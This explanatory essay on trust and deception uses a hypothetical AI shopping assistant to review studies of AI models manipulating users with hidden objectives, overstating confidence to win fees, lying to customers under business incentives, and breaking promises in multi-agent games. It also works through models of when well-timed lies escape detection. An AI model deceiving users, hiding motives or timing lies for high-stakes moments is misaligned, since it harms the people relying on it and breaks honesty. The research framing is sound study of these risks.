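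It is less clear whether people presume that a machine is honest to the same degree as they do with each other. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, suspect that people may be even less guarded with AI. Consumers know that advertisers want to sell them something, so they discount the claims, but users seldom imagine that an AI assistant has a hidden motive.

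### How small the discovery probability can be

Sabour and colleagues tested what happens when an assistant has a hidden incentive to steer people towards harmful choices. They gave 233 people three hypothetical decisions each. Some chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothing shop. Others decided how to handle low self-esteem, a conflict with a friend and criticism at work. Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that did not exist or a cheap device with an expensive subscription.

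Participants rated the options, discussed them with an advisor for at least ten turns, and rated them again. All the advisors ran on GPT-4o and had information about the participant's personality. One tried to help. Another had secret instructions to promote a particular harmful option. It scored 100 points for steering the participant to that option, 50 for a different harmful option and none for the good one. The third had the same instructions and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

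| | Helpful advisor | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted to a harmful option, financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Shifted to a harmful option, emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Called the advisor helpful, financial | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Called the advisor helpful, emotional | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned a possible hidden motive, financial | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
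| Mentioned a possible hidden motive, emotional | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The 2025 version of the paper is inconsistent about two of these figures. For financial decisions, its summary gives 35.8% for the helpful advisor and 62.3% for the one with a plain hidden objective, while its results give 28.3% and 61.4%. The gap between the advisors is large either way. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the final version in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the final version reports that a hidden objective raised the odds of preferring a worse option roughly five to eight times, with shifts of up to 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones.

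The last two rows of the table show roughly how seldom people notice. In the financial decisions, 13.2% of people whose advisor had only a hidden objective mentioned a possible ulterior motive after three conversations. If each conversation had the same independent chance of raising suspicion, that chance was about 5% for this advisor and about 11% for the advisor with tactics. Both are well below the 25% in the buyer's example. With a discovery probability of 5% and a deception rate of 2%, she would have an 82% chance of discovering nothing in 200 mornings.

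These estimates could be too low or too high. Nobody asked participants about hidden motives, so some may have had suspicions they didn't mention. But suspecting a motive falls short of learning that a particular recommendation was false, and each percentage describes only about 39 people. The advisors with hidden objectives also pursued them in every conversation, so each participant had three chances to see the same kind of behaviour. A buyer who hears one lie in 50 mornings would have fewer examples to compare.

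People may have noticed so little partly because the advisors said few things that anyone could catch as false. In the financial conversations, only 3.9% of the third advisor's responses used fabricated information, while 29.8% relied on pleasant feelings and 23.1% on diverting attention. The tactics also backfired slightly, because more than twice as many people noticed a motive in the financial decisions, while harmful shifts were no more common. An advisor that recommends the wrong option and gives ordinary reasons may therefore be harder to discover than one that tries hard to manipulate.

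People's resistance may have weakened with use. In the emotional decisions, participants were somewhat more likely to shift to a harmful option in later conversations than in earlier ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06) and covers only three conversations. The choices were also hypothetical, so participants had no money at risk and no reason to check anything.

Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports a similar effect in writing tools. In experiments with more than 2,500 people, biased AI suggestions shifted participants' views on subjects such as the death penalty without their being aware of it. Autocomplete suggestions are not advice about a decision, but the experiments show that influence can go unnoticed even when the text is fully visible.

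Bad advice can also leave people too sure of themselves to check. The clearest evidence comes from the film-question experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), in which a model made errors without anyone telling it to mislead. The paper reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, and the third measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100.

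| | Average confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 29.6 | 28% |
| AI, no money at stake | 75.9 | 10% |
| No AI, money at stake | 37.7 | 33% |
| AI, money at stake | 73.5 | 17% |

Without AI, people were about as confident as they were accurate. When they had AI and no money was at stake, their confidence more than doubled, while their accuracy fell by almost two thirds. When money was at stake, they consulted the AI on an average of 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44 and answered more questions correctly, but they remained almost as confident.

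In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines. With no money at stake, participants who saw the advice answered 7% of the questions correctly, compared with 27% for those who saw none. With money at stake, those who saw the advice answered 14% correctly, while the others stayed at 27%. Some participants evidently followed the advice on questions they would have got right without it. Participants could decline to answer but rarely did.

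Someone who feels 76% sure has less reason to phone the other wholesaler than someone who feels 30% sure, so false confidence should lower the discovery probability. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants checked the advice elsewhere, so this step is untested. They also say it is not yet known whether people stop admitting ignorance to the same degree when the AI is usually right. The buyer's high confidence would be justified on 98% of mornings, but she would feel just as certain on the other 2%, so she could not use that feeling as a warning.

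### When one discovered lie ends reliance

Everything so far favours high reliance if the buyer counts a discovered lie as one bad recommendation among 200. But she could reasonably treat it as evidence about what kind of assistant she has.

Suppose she believes that some assistants never lie and others occasionally lie for a commission, and she starts out 95% sure that hers is the first kind. An assistant of the second kind, with the deception rate and discovery probability in her example, would still have a 37% chance of getting through 199 mornings without her discovering a lie. If hers does so, she should then be 98% sure that it is honest. If she discovers a lie on the 200th morning and can tell that it was deliberate, her confidence should fall to zero. The long honest record should not prevent this drop, because an assistant that seldom lies would often have produced the same record.

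Whether she keeps following the advice depends on how often she thinks the second kind lies. If she guesses 10%, she expects to gain by following only if each lie loses her less than 9 units. If a lie loses her 20, she will stop. But at the true rate of 2%, she would have gained an average of 0.58 units a morning by carrying on, or 116 over the next 200 mornings. She can therefore lose more by giving up the advice after discovering a lie than she lost from the lie itself. Lies she doesn't discover can also keep her following advice at a net loss.

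This calculation requires her to know that she has found a lie, but most discoveries are more ambiguous. If she learns only that the other wholesaler was cheaper, an error explains it just as well, and people seem to react little to a single error. In Dhuliawala's game, one confident error had no statistically significant effect on bets. Jones's participants had trouble telling deliberate falsehoods from mistakes even after four in a row. The advisor keeps most of its influence if the buyer thinks the lie was a mistake, but risks losing it if she discovers the commission at the same time, because knowing the motive lets her predict the next lie.

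As with errors, a lie damages trust more when it is discovered early. If the learner with the uniform prior discovers her first lie on the tenth morning, she estimates the deception rate at 2/12, or 17%, and keeps following the advice only if a lie loses her less than 5 times what honest advice gains her. If she discovers it on the 200th morning, the limit is 100 times.

The buyer may also hear about the lies from somebody else. A buyer who learns from experience will tend to give rare lies too little weight, but Hertwig's students reacted strongly to a rare loss when they read about it. Hertwig and colleagues illustrate the difference with vaccination. Parents who read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccine may worry more than doctors who have given it for years without seeing one. Likewise, a news story that the assistant steers one order in 50 towards a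 paying wholesaler could reduce the buyer's reliance more than the one lie she caught herself.

Such a story becomes more likely as the number of users grows. If 1,000 buyers use the same assistant for 200 mornings each, it tells 4,000 lies and the buyers discover about 1,000. The average buyer discovers one lie and can put it down to bad luck. Anyone who collected the buyers' complaints would find that these recommendations had favoured the same wholesaler. Rare deception is therefore safest for the advisor when its users do not share their experiences.

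How the buyer reacts to discovering a deception also depends on her alternatives. If she can phone both wholesalers in five minutes, mild suspicion is enough to make her stop using the assistant. Similarly, a small loss of confidence was enough to make Dietvorst's participants reject a model when they had to accept or reject it altogether. If checking prices would take the buyer an hour, she may keep using the assistant but check large orders more carefully.

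The buyer's first reaction to the lie can also last longer than the evidence warrants. If she keeps following the assistant's advice, each uneventful morning makes the lie seem more like an exception. If she stops, she gets no new evidence, so her estimate of the assistant's honesty doesn't change. When two buyers discover the same lie on the same day, the slightly more worried one could therefore never open the assistant again, while the other relies on it for years.

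## When does it pay an advisor to be honest most of the time?

If the produce buyer drops the assistant after discovering one lie, the company that runs it loses every later commission. The lies considered so far could fall at random, but a company that expects this loss has reason to choose which mornings to lie on. Economists have used mathematical models and a laboratory game between people to work out when a well-timed lie is profitable. The evidence on AI comes from language models interacting with simulated users or with each other.

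Suppose the buyer will leave for good once she discovers a lie. A lie then pays the company only if

commission > discovery probability × value of keeping her

Mostly honest advice is the most profitable policy when customers are fairly likely to discover lies and a few decisions earn the company far more than the others. Suppose keeping a customer is worth 100 units to the company, and she discovers one lie in four and leaves when she does. A lie is then worth telling only if it earns a commission above 25. If an ordinary order brings 8 and a wedding order 60, the company would deceive her about weddings and advise her honestly about everything else. If she discovered only one lie in 20, the threshold would fall to 5 and every order would be worth lying about.

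### Building trust and spending it

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, analysed a listener who does not know what her advisor wants. A friendly advisor shares her interests and tells the truth, while a hostile one gains when she decides badly. In each round, she hears a report, acts on it, learns the truth and revises her opinion of the advisor. True reports make the advisor more credible, but one exposed lie ends its credibility because only a hostile advisor lies. A hostile advisor can therefore build trust by giving good advice while little is at stake, then exploit that trust by lying later.

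A two-round game shows the trade-off. In each round, a hostile advisor reports whether a hidden number is 0 or 1, and the listener then guesses the number. She can hedge by naming any value in between. She loses the square of her distance from the truth, multiplied by the stakes of the round, and the advisor gains whatever she loses. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that a report of 1 is false, her best guess is 0.8. With stakes of 1, she then loses 0.04 if the report is true and 0.64 if it is a lie. Once she has caught the advisor lying, she ignores it, guesses 0.5 and loses 0.25 whatever it reports.

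Let her start at even odds that the advisor is friendly. The first round has stakes of 1, the second has stakes of *S*, and *x* is the chance that a hostile advisor lies in the first round. Over both rounds, the hostile advisor gains

lying first: (1 − *x*/2)² + *S*/4

telling the truth first, then lying: (*x*/2)² + *S*/(2 − *x*)²

In equilibrium, the listener correctly anticipates *x* and the hostile advisor cannot do better by changing it, so the two gains must be equal. With equal stakes in both rounds, *x* is 68%. If the second round has ten times the stakes of the first, *x* falls to 25%, so the hostile advisor usually tells the truth in the first round.

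The chance that a hostile advisor lies in the first round cannot be zero. If hostile advisors never lied in that round, both kinds of advisor would give the same true report. The listener would learn nothing about which kind they had, and the hostile advisor would have given good advice without earning any trust.

### How much a clean record proves

The same reasoning tells the buyer how much to conclude from a run of good advice. Let her start at even odds that the assistant is honest, and suppose that a deceiver would tell the truth with probability *t* on any given morning. After *n* true answers in a row,

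probability that it is honest = 1 / (1 + *t*ⁿ)

| A deceiver would tell the truth | After 10 true answers | After 100 true answers | True answers needed to reach 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 0.90 | over 0.99 | 10 |
| 90% of the time | 0.74 | over 0.99 | 21 |
| 98% of the time | 0.55 | 0.88 | 109 |
| always, until a big order | 0.50 | 0.50 | no number is enough |

Ten true answers are good evidence that an advisor is not a frequent liar, but hardly any evidence that it is not a rare one. The table also assumes that the buyer learns the truth every morning. If she discovered only one lie in four, she would need 439 mornings without discovering a lie to be 90% sure that her advisor was not the 2% liar.

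The assistant's next recommendation can be low-risk even when she has only weak evidence about whether it is honest. If a deceiver lies at random in 2% of its answers, ten true answers still leave a 45% chance that she has the deceiver, but only a 0.9% chance that the next answer is false. If the deceiver instead lies 20% of the time, the chance of a false answer is 1.9%, even though ten true answers make her far surer that the assistant is honest. The danger is in the last row, where the deceiver always waits for a big order before lying. The first big recommendation then has a 50% chance of being a lie, however many small ones were true.

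### Honest mistakes as cover

In Sobel's model, a single false report proves to the listener that the advisor is dishonest. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended the model to advisors who are sometimes wrong by accident, such as company insiders and market "gurus" with good but imperfect private information. Because a false announcement may be an honest mistake, opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly without investors ever becoming certain that they are dishonest.

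Suppose an honest assistant names the wrong wholesaler 5% of the time and a deceptive one 15% of the time. If a buyer is 90% sure that her assistant is honest and learns that it was wrong once, her confidence should drop to 75%, whereas the confidence of Sobel's listener would drop to zero. About ten correct recommendations would then bring the buyer's confidence back to 90%.

An assistant that lies less often is even harder to identify. If an honest assistant's recommendations fail 5% of the time and this one adds one lie per hundred, the buyer has to distinguish a 6% failure rate from a 5% one. She would need to see the outcomes of about 2,000 recommendations before the difference reached two standard errors.

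### What people did when they could choose when to lie

During the Second World War, German counter-intelligence captured radio operators of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and kept sending Moscow accurate reports from their transmitters. The Germans presumably wanted Moscow to believe a false report at a decisive moment. The scheme did not quite work, because the network's leader, who had pretended to cooperate after his arrest, got a warning through.

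Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, turned this situation into a laboratory game. It used the guessing task and payoffs above but lasted 20 rounds, and round five counted five times as much as any other. One in five senders was a machine that always told the truth. The rest were people who earned more when the receiver guessed badly. Receivers did not know which kind of sender they had, but after every round they learned whether the report had been true. In the main version, human senders had to lie in about half of the rounds but chose which ones, and receivers knew this rate.

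About 27% of the human senders told the truth four times and then lied in the fifth round, while the game's equilibrium predicts about 14%. These senders also earned more than the others, whereas in equilibrium all strategies in use should earn the same. Receivers trusted a clean record too much in the fifth round, when it mattered most.

In their 2010 theory of deception, Ettinger and Jehiel propose that many people know how often others lie on average but not how the lying varies with the situation. A receiver like this assumes that a human sender is 50% likely to lie in every round. A human would then send four true reports in a row only 1 time in 16, while a machine always would, so after four true reports the receiver's belief that the sender is a machine rises from 20% to 80%. The receiver therefore expects a 10% chance of a lie in the fifth round. But if a quarter of human senders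 plan to tell the truth until the fifth round and then lie, and the rest lie at random, the real chance is 50%.

With those proportions, the theory also gives 27% for the share of senders who follow the pattern, which matches the data. This match is less impressive than it looks because Ettinger and Jehiel chose the proportions to fit the results. But the same proportions also fit versions in which the fifth round counted ten times as much, or only a tenth of the senders were machines. The equilibrium predicts more deception in the first version and less in the second, but neither change occurred.

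In the version where the game ended right after the important round, only 5% of senders told the truth four times and then lied. This result fits neither theory, because both imply that cutting the later rounds should make no difference. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that senders are less inclined to expect a naive receiver when the important round comes last, but they did not test this.

The buyer could make the same mistake as the receivers if she reads that assistants of this kind lie about 2% of the time and applies that rate to every order, including the one for the wedding. The rate could be accurate on average but far too low for the wedding order.

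### Do language models time their deception?

Three studies from 2026 examined what language models do when they can gain from deception and the interaction continues. The listener was a mathematical rule in one study, a simulated customer in another, and other language models in the third, so none of the studies had human users.

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that can overstate its confidence. The agent says whether its confidence in a task is high or low, and the user either pays it a fee to try or does the task herself. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails, and the user sees its performance only when she hires it. Arghal and colleagues proved that honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium in a two-round game. If the user believed every report, she would blame a failure on bad luck, so the agent would lose nothing by overstating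 its confidence.

They then put a language model in the agent's place and told the model its true chance of success, so it could not overstate its confidence through ignorance. They asked for its first-round reports in 100 situations, which varied in how much the user trusted the agent and how much the next round was worth. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It almost never understated its chances, reporting high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete.

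The model's bluffing changed about as the theory predicts for an agent with a fragile reputation. The rate stayed roughly level while the next fee mattered enough, then rose by 12 percentage points once the current fee outweighed the risk. But it rose by a similar 16 points when the agent's reputation was secure enough to survive a failure, where bluffing every time was most profitable. The model seems to have bluffed less often than that partly because it predicted that the user would accept a high-confidence report only 68% of the time, when she always would.

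The model also overstated its chances of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. When asked directly, it was 82% confident on average and 73% accurate. In the game, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from about 10 points to 19. Its confidence also became a weaker guide to which answers were right. When asked directly, it was 29 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, but in the game the difference was only 14 points. A user who knew that the model exaggerated could discount its reports, but this would not restore the lost information about which answers were more likely to be right.

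*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents in areas such as refunds, insurance claims and debt collection. The researchers first asked each model a neutral question to check that it knew what the company owed the customer. They then gave it either a private business reason to prefer the other outcome, with no mention of lying, or an explicit instruction to deny the claim and invent a reason. A simulated customer dealt with 14 cases in each area, and its memory and trust carried over from one case to the next. The customer was entitled to the requested outcome in 64 of the 112 cases. The rates below cover only those of the 64 in which the model had passed the knowledge check.

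| Share of cases with a lie (range over three levels of starting trust) | Business incentive only | Instruction to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0–2% | 0–2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–16% | 86–88% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30–44% | 89–94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47–50% | 94–98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52–54% | 86–87% |

Across all 18 models, the average lying rate was about 24% with the incentive alone and 69% with the instruction. Both averages hardly changed with the customer's starting trust, but lies worked more often on trusting customers, who checked fewer claims. Among the 11 models that lied most under the incentive, 18% of lies succeeded against the wariest customers and 58% against the most trusting.

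A hostile advisor in Sobel's model would adjust its lying to how much the listener believes it. These AI models did not appear to do so, but the test was weak. Nobody told them how much the customer trusted them, and the published rates combine early and late cases, which would hide a model that was honest early on and lied later.

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened round by round. Groups of five agents, all running on the same model, played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would do, and then acted. In one game, the Diner's Dilemma, agents split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering an expensive meal while the others order cheap ones. The announcements are more like promises than advice, because they are about the agent's own next move.

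No model was consistently honest or dishonest. GPT-5.2 broke 15% of its announcements in one game and 97% in another. The range was 10–99% for Llama 4 Maverick and 0–62% for Claude Opus 4.6. The changes over time varied as much:

| Model and game | Broken announcements, first round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Diner's Dilemma | 90–100% | 90–100% throughout |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Diner's Dilemma | 100% | 6% in the second, then 12–28% |
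| GPT-5.2, Public Goods | 97–100% | 1% in the ninth |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Weakest Link | 72% | 10% in the last |
| GPT-5.2, Volunteer's Dilemma | 10% | 33–38% by the fifth, and still high afterwards |

Sobel's hostile advisor starts honest and lies later. Most of the agents Shi and colleagues tested either started dishonest and became more honest, or did not change. The only case of rising deception was GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless somebody makes a sacrifice for the group. These results do not refute Sobel's theory, because every round had the same stakes, so the agents had no high-stakes round to save their credibility for.

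Some broken announcements helped the group. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents usually announced an expensive meal and then ordered a cheap one, which left the whole group better off than if they had ordered what they announced.

Many of these breaches were deliberate, judging by the agents' private plans. In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaches were already in the agent's plan for that round. In the one case where deception rose over time, only 4.5% were. There, GPT-5.2 mostly announced what it planned to do and then changed course after hearing the others, which looks more like opportunism than building a reputation in order to exploit it. Shi and colleagues add that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the decision.

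### Planned and irregular deception

An assistant that lies one morning in fifty may be following a plan that spans many mornings, or its lies may depend on accidental details, such as how the buyer words her question. A plan for a single round, like those in Shi's games, is compatible with either explanation. The buyer faces much the same difficulty in both cases, because a long run of good advice proves little.

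When she should expect the next lie, though, depends on whether the company plans its lies. If it does, she should expect them on big orders, after she has come to trust the assistant, and where she is unlikely to check. If the lies are irregular, a wedding order is no more likely to draw one than a routine lettuce order, although a lie about the wedding would cost her more. Wrongly assuming that the lies are planned could even harm her, because she might stop checking small orders, where most of the lies occur.

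To tell the two apart, researchers would have to vary the stakes while keeping the listener's trust and the number of past rounds the same, and see whether lying changes with the stakes. Arghal and colleagues came closest. They varied how much the future was worth, and their model's behavior changed in response, but they collected reports only for the first round. No study covered here shows a language model giving good advice over many rounds in order to deceive someone later.

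A company can also make the plan itself, deciding which orders to steer and leaving the model to write the recommendation. The lies would then follow the company's interests even if the model had no strategy. Most of the 18 customer-service models usually lied when instructed to, including some that seldom lied when given only the incentive. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never lied when instructed to, so a company using either model might find such a plan hard to carry out.

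## Do people forgive a lying AI less readily than a mistaken one?

Suppose the produce buyer finds that the assistant sent her to the more expensive wholesaler because of a delivery charge that does not exist. She may use it again the next morning if she thinks it misread a price list, but she has reason to stay away much longer if she thinks it invented the charge to earn a commission.

Experiments with human partners suggest that a loss does more lasting damage to trust when it involves a lie. The studies of machines described below examine errors rather than lies, and it is unclear how often users would recognise an AI's lie as a lie.

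### Failures of competence and failures of integrity

Psychologists who study broken trust distinguish failures of *competence*, where someone lacks the skill for a task, from failures of *integrity*, where someone breaks a principle such as honesty. Knowledge at Wharton illustrates the difference with a friend who forgets to return a rented DVD and a friend who says he returned it when it is still on his television. The DVD is late either way, but most people would probably be more reluctant to lend something to the second friend.

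*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) explains why a single lie can damage trust so much. Skilled people sometimes fail because they are tired or the task is hard, so one failure is weak evidence of low ability. One success at a difficult task is much stronger evidence of skill, since unskilled people rarely manage it. For honesty, the bad act is the stronger evidence. Dishonest people tell the truth whenever it suits them, so one honest act proves little, but one lie strongly suggests dishonesty because people do not expect an honest person to cheat at all.

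Bayes' rule gives the same asymmetry if mistakes and lies occur at rates like these. Suppose a competent assistant names the wrong wholesaler 5% of the time and an incompetent one 20%. If the buyer is 90% sure that hers is competent, one mistake should lower her confidence to 69%, and about eight correct recommendations should restore it. Now suppose a dishonest assistant tells a recognisable lie 2% of the time, while an honest one does something that looks just like a lie 0.1% of the time. If she is 90% sure that hers is honest, one apparent lie should lower her confidence to 31%. She would then need about 156 honest recommendations to get back to 90%, because even a dishonest assistant is honest 98% of the time.

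### Trust after a selfish act and after a lie

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, tracked trust among 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, over seven rounds of a game. In each round, participants could keep $6 or pass it to a partner. If they passed it, the money tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to return.

In every game, the fictitious partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Participants who kept their money still learned what the partner would have returned, so everyone saw the same behaviour.

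The messages varied between participants. Before each of the first two rounds, half of the participants got a note falsely saying that the partner would return $12. Before the third round, some participants received a promise that the partner would return $9 every time, some an apology for the first two rounds, some both, and the rest neither. Participants knew that messages cost the partner nothing.

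The reported earnings imply these rates of passing money:

| Message before round 3 | Rounds 3–6, no earlier lies | Rounds 3–6, after lies | Projected long run, no earlier lies | Projected long run, after lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 36% | 89% | 52% |
| Promise | 85% | 47% | 90% | 60% |
| Apology | 62% | 39% | 92% | 58% |
| Promise and apology | 79% | 50% | 86% | 73% |

If the partner had been selfish but had not lied, good behaviour alone eventually restored trust, and no message detectably increased trust further in the long run. Among people who received no message before round 3, earlier lies reduced the projected long-run rate of trust by 37 percentage points.

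The lies did not make people more distrustful straight away. In the third round, people with a lying partner were as likely to pass money as people whose partner had only been selfish. The gap then grew to 15 points in the fourth round, 30 in the fifth and 36 in the sixth, because people whose partner had lied responded more slowly to the same good behaviour. Kim and Ferrin's account would predict this, since honest acts are weak evidence of honesty.

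The promise was also much less effective after lies. It raised the rate of passing in the third round by 58 points among people whose partner had not lied to them, but by only about 7 points among those whose partner had. The apology had no detectable effect in either group. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a different apology might have worked, because theirs gave no explanation and offered no compensation.

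The paper concludes that trust never fully recovers after deception, but four rounds of good behaviour are too few to show this. The long-run figures are projections from a statistical model, and the 37-point difference has a standard error of 17 points. Lost money may also explain part of the effect, because the false promises led people to pass money more often and so gave them more to resent. Among people who later received no message, those with a lying partner had passed money 71% of the time in the first two rounds, compared with 45% for the others.

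The experiment also did not compare a lie with a mistake. Both kinds of partner kept the $18 on purpose, so the difference between them shows the effect of adding a lie to a selfish act. An honest mistake might have reduced trust less than either selfish act did.

Averaged over all the groups, a lying partner would have made $12.10 a round instead of $8.53 in the first two rounds, and then $3.95 instead of $6.48 in each of the next four. The lies gained about $7 in total and then cost about $2.50 a round, so the liar would have been worse off after three more rounds. Participants discovered both lies at once, but a company whose customers discover one lie in four would keep the gain for longer.

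These participants saw their partner behave well even in rounds when they kept their own money, so if the buyer stops using the assistant, she may recover less trust than they did.

### Apologies and denials

Kim and Ferrin's experiments tested *trust repair*, which is what someone says or does to restore trust after violating it. In the first, 200 students played a manager hiring a tax accountant and watched a video of an interview. The recruiter told the applicant that, according to her references, she had filed an incorrect tax return in her last job. In one version she had not known the tax rules, and in the other she had understated a client's income on purpose. The applicant then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

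A separate group of 71 students rated the applicant just before and just after the accusation, without hearing her response. The table combines both groups' ratings of how willing they were to hire her, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Accused of not knowing the rules | Accused of acting on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Before the accusation | 5.28 | 4.84 |
| Straight after it | 3.26 | 2.00 |
| After an apology | 4.56 | 3.57 |
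| After a denial | 4.22 | 4.45 |

An accusation of deliberate dishonesty lowered willingness to hire the job candidate by 2.8 points, compared with 2.0 for an accusation of ignorance. An apology worked slightly better than a denial when she was accused of ignorance, but a denial worked better by almost a point when she was accused of dishonesty.

Kim and colleagues' explanation is that a person who apologizes admits guilt but also signals that they will do better. Admitting to ignorance does little harm because people believe ignorance can be cured, but admitting to dishonesty confirms the one fact people treat as decisive, and a promise to be honest in future does little to offset it.

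According to Fuoli et al., experiments on trust between people have consistently found this advantage for denial when someone is accused of deliberate abuse. Silence does badly in both cases. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues tested it in two laboratory studies in different countries, reported in *Silence Speaks Volumes* (2007). They argue that silence, like an apology, leaves the suspicion of guilt in place and, like a denial, gives no sign of improvement.

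In those cases nobody knew whether the accusation was true. Kim and Ferrin's second experiment, with 444 students, added an official ruling after the applicant's response. The ratings of applicants whom the ruling found guilty complicate the idea that people always punish dishonesty more:

| Found guilty | Honesty and principles | Competence | Willingness to hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the rules, apologised | 4.60 | 4.30 | 4.21 |
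| Did not know the rules, denied it | 2.62 | 4.10 | 2.85 |
| Acted on purpose, apologised | 2.63 | 5.78 | 4.07 |
| Acted on purpose, denied it | 2.72 | 5.11 | 2.82 |

Among applicants who apologised, students thought the deliberate offender far less honest than the ignorant one, but they were about equally willing to hire either, with no detectable difference. The ruling may have blurred this comparison, because it used the word "malfeasance" whichever accusation the students had heard. The students also thought the deliberate offender more competent, which may have made up for her dishonesty. The buyer might likewise decide that an assistant able to cheat her is competent enough to be useful, and keep it for orders that pay no commission.

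Kim and colleagues warn that people barely punished deliberate offenders for lying about their guilt. This is true of perceived honesty and most other ratings, but willingness to hire, the measure closest to reliance, was 1.25 points lower after a false denial than after an apology. For the applicant who had acted out of ignorance, a false denial also lowered perceived honesty by about two points, to the same level as the applicant who had acted on purpose, because lying turned her mistake into a failure of integrity.

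These students judged a stranger once, in a hypothetical job interview, and the offence had harmed somebody else. Different responses may work better in repeated dealings. Kim and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Bottom and others in which admitting an offence restored cooperation better than denying it when the interaction had been short, but worse when it had been longer.

### Recovery without any repair

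Trust sometimes returns without an apology, and even while the faults continue. Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson (2024), in *Do Mistakes Matter?*, tested this with two robots built to help people who cannot wash or feed themselves. One wiped shaving cream off a participant's leg, and the other offered food on a spoon. Each did its task nine times. The first three attempts went well, and the researchers programmed errors into three of the last six. The bathing robot might stop wiping too early or press down on the leg, and the feeding robot might catch its spoon on the bowl and fling food at the participant.

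Ten younger adults (median age 26) tried both robots and rated their trust after every third attempt. Their trust in the bathing robot fell when the errors began, then returned almost to its starting level over the last three attempts, even though the errors continued. Their trust in the feeding robot fell and stayed low. Nine older adults (median age 83) tried only the feeding robot, and their ratings did not change detectably.

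Wald and colleagues do not know why trust recovered in one task but not the other. They suggest that participants may have found the bathing errors less serious or noticed them less. When the researchers asked nine of the younger adults whether the robots had done what they expected, six mentioned an error by the bathing robot and eight mentioned one by the feeding robot. Only four of the nine older adults mentioned any error.

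The study had only ten participants, so trust returning to its starting level means only that the researchers could not detect a remaining difference. They also measured ratings rather than reliance, because participants could only watch the robot work. Still, the study shows that trust can recover even when performance does not. The buyer's confidence could return in the same way if she got used to an occasional high invoice. In Dhuliawala's betting game, however, people still bet less long after the AI's confident errors had stopped, so trust can also recover more slowly than performance.

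### Whether a machine's lie counts as a lie

People penalize an AI for dishonesty only if they perceive it as dishonest. Rezaei Khavas (2021), in *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, notes that research on automation has traditionally treated machines as having no motives. On that view, people don't worry that a machine will betray them, and every fault is a failure of competence. Trust in people also has a moral side, which includes sincerity and ethics. Rezaei Khavas describes more recent work that extends this moral side to robots, because people attribute intentions to machines that behave more like humans.

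People may judge a fluent chatbot morally in a way they would not judge a thermostat. But even if users see a possible motive for deception, they can't tell from that alone which false statements were lies and which were mistakes. In Jones's experiments, the advisor had instructions to mislead participants, yet they thought it was about as likely to have been mistaken as deceptive.

Kim and Ferrin's results suggest that an advisor can benefit when people mistake its lie for an error. In both versions of their story, a job applicant had filed the same incorrect return, and only the explanation differed. When nobody could verify the accusation, apologizing for ignorance left her about a point better off than apologizing for acting on purpose. A deceptive assistant that says it misread the delivery terms could gain a similar advantage, though this extrapolates from a job interview, and people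 may judge a chatbot differently.

The confusion can also hurt honest advisors. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played a student choosing courses with the help of a human advisor. In some versions, the advisor at first missed an invalid choice, then found the problem in a rule book, found it by asking an AI assistant to check, or was alerted by an AI that monitored the conversation automatically. Every participant ended up with a correct schedule.

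The advisor's mistake lowered ratings of expertise by about 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged over the three arrangements. It also lowered ratings of integrity by about 0.4 points, although nothing suggested that the advisor had been dishonest. Ordinary mistakes seem to make people doubt an advisor's character to some extent, at least with human advisors. Without AI, overall trust in the advisor was 85 out of 100 with no mistake and 64 after one.

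Participants trusted the AI no more when it had caught an error than when there had been none to catch. The stated likelihood of using the advisor again fell by 2.0 points without AI and by 0.6 with automatic monitoring, but the study was too small to tell whether that difference was real. Participants met the advisor once and reported intentions, so the experiment cannot show how their trust would have changed over later visits.

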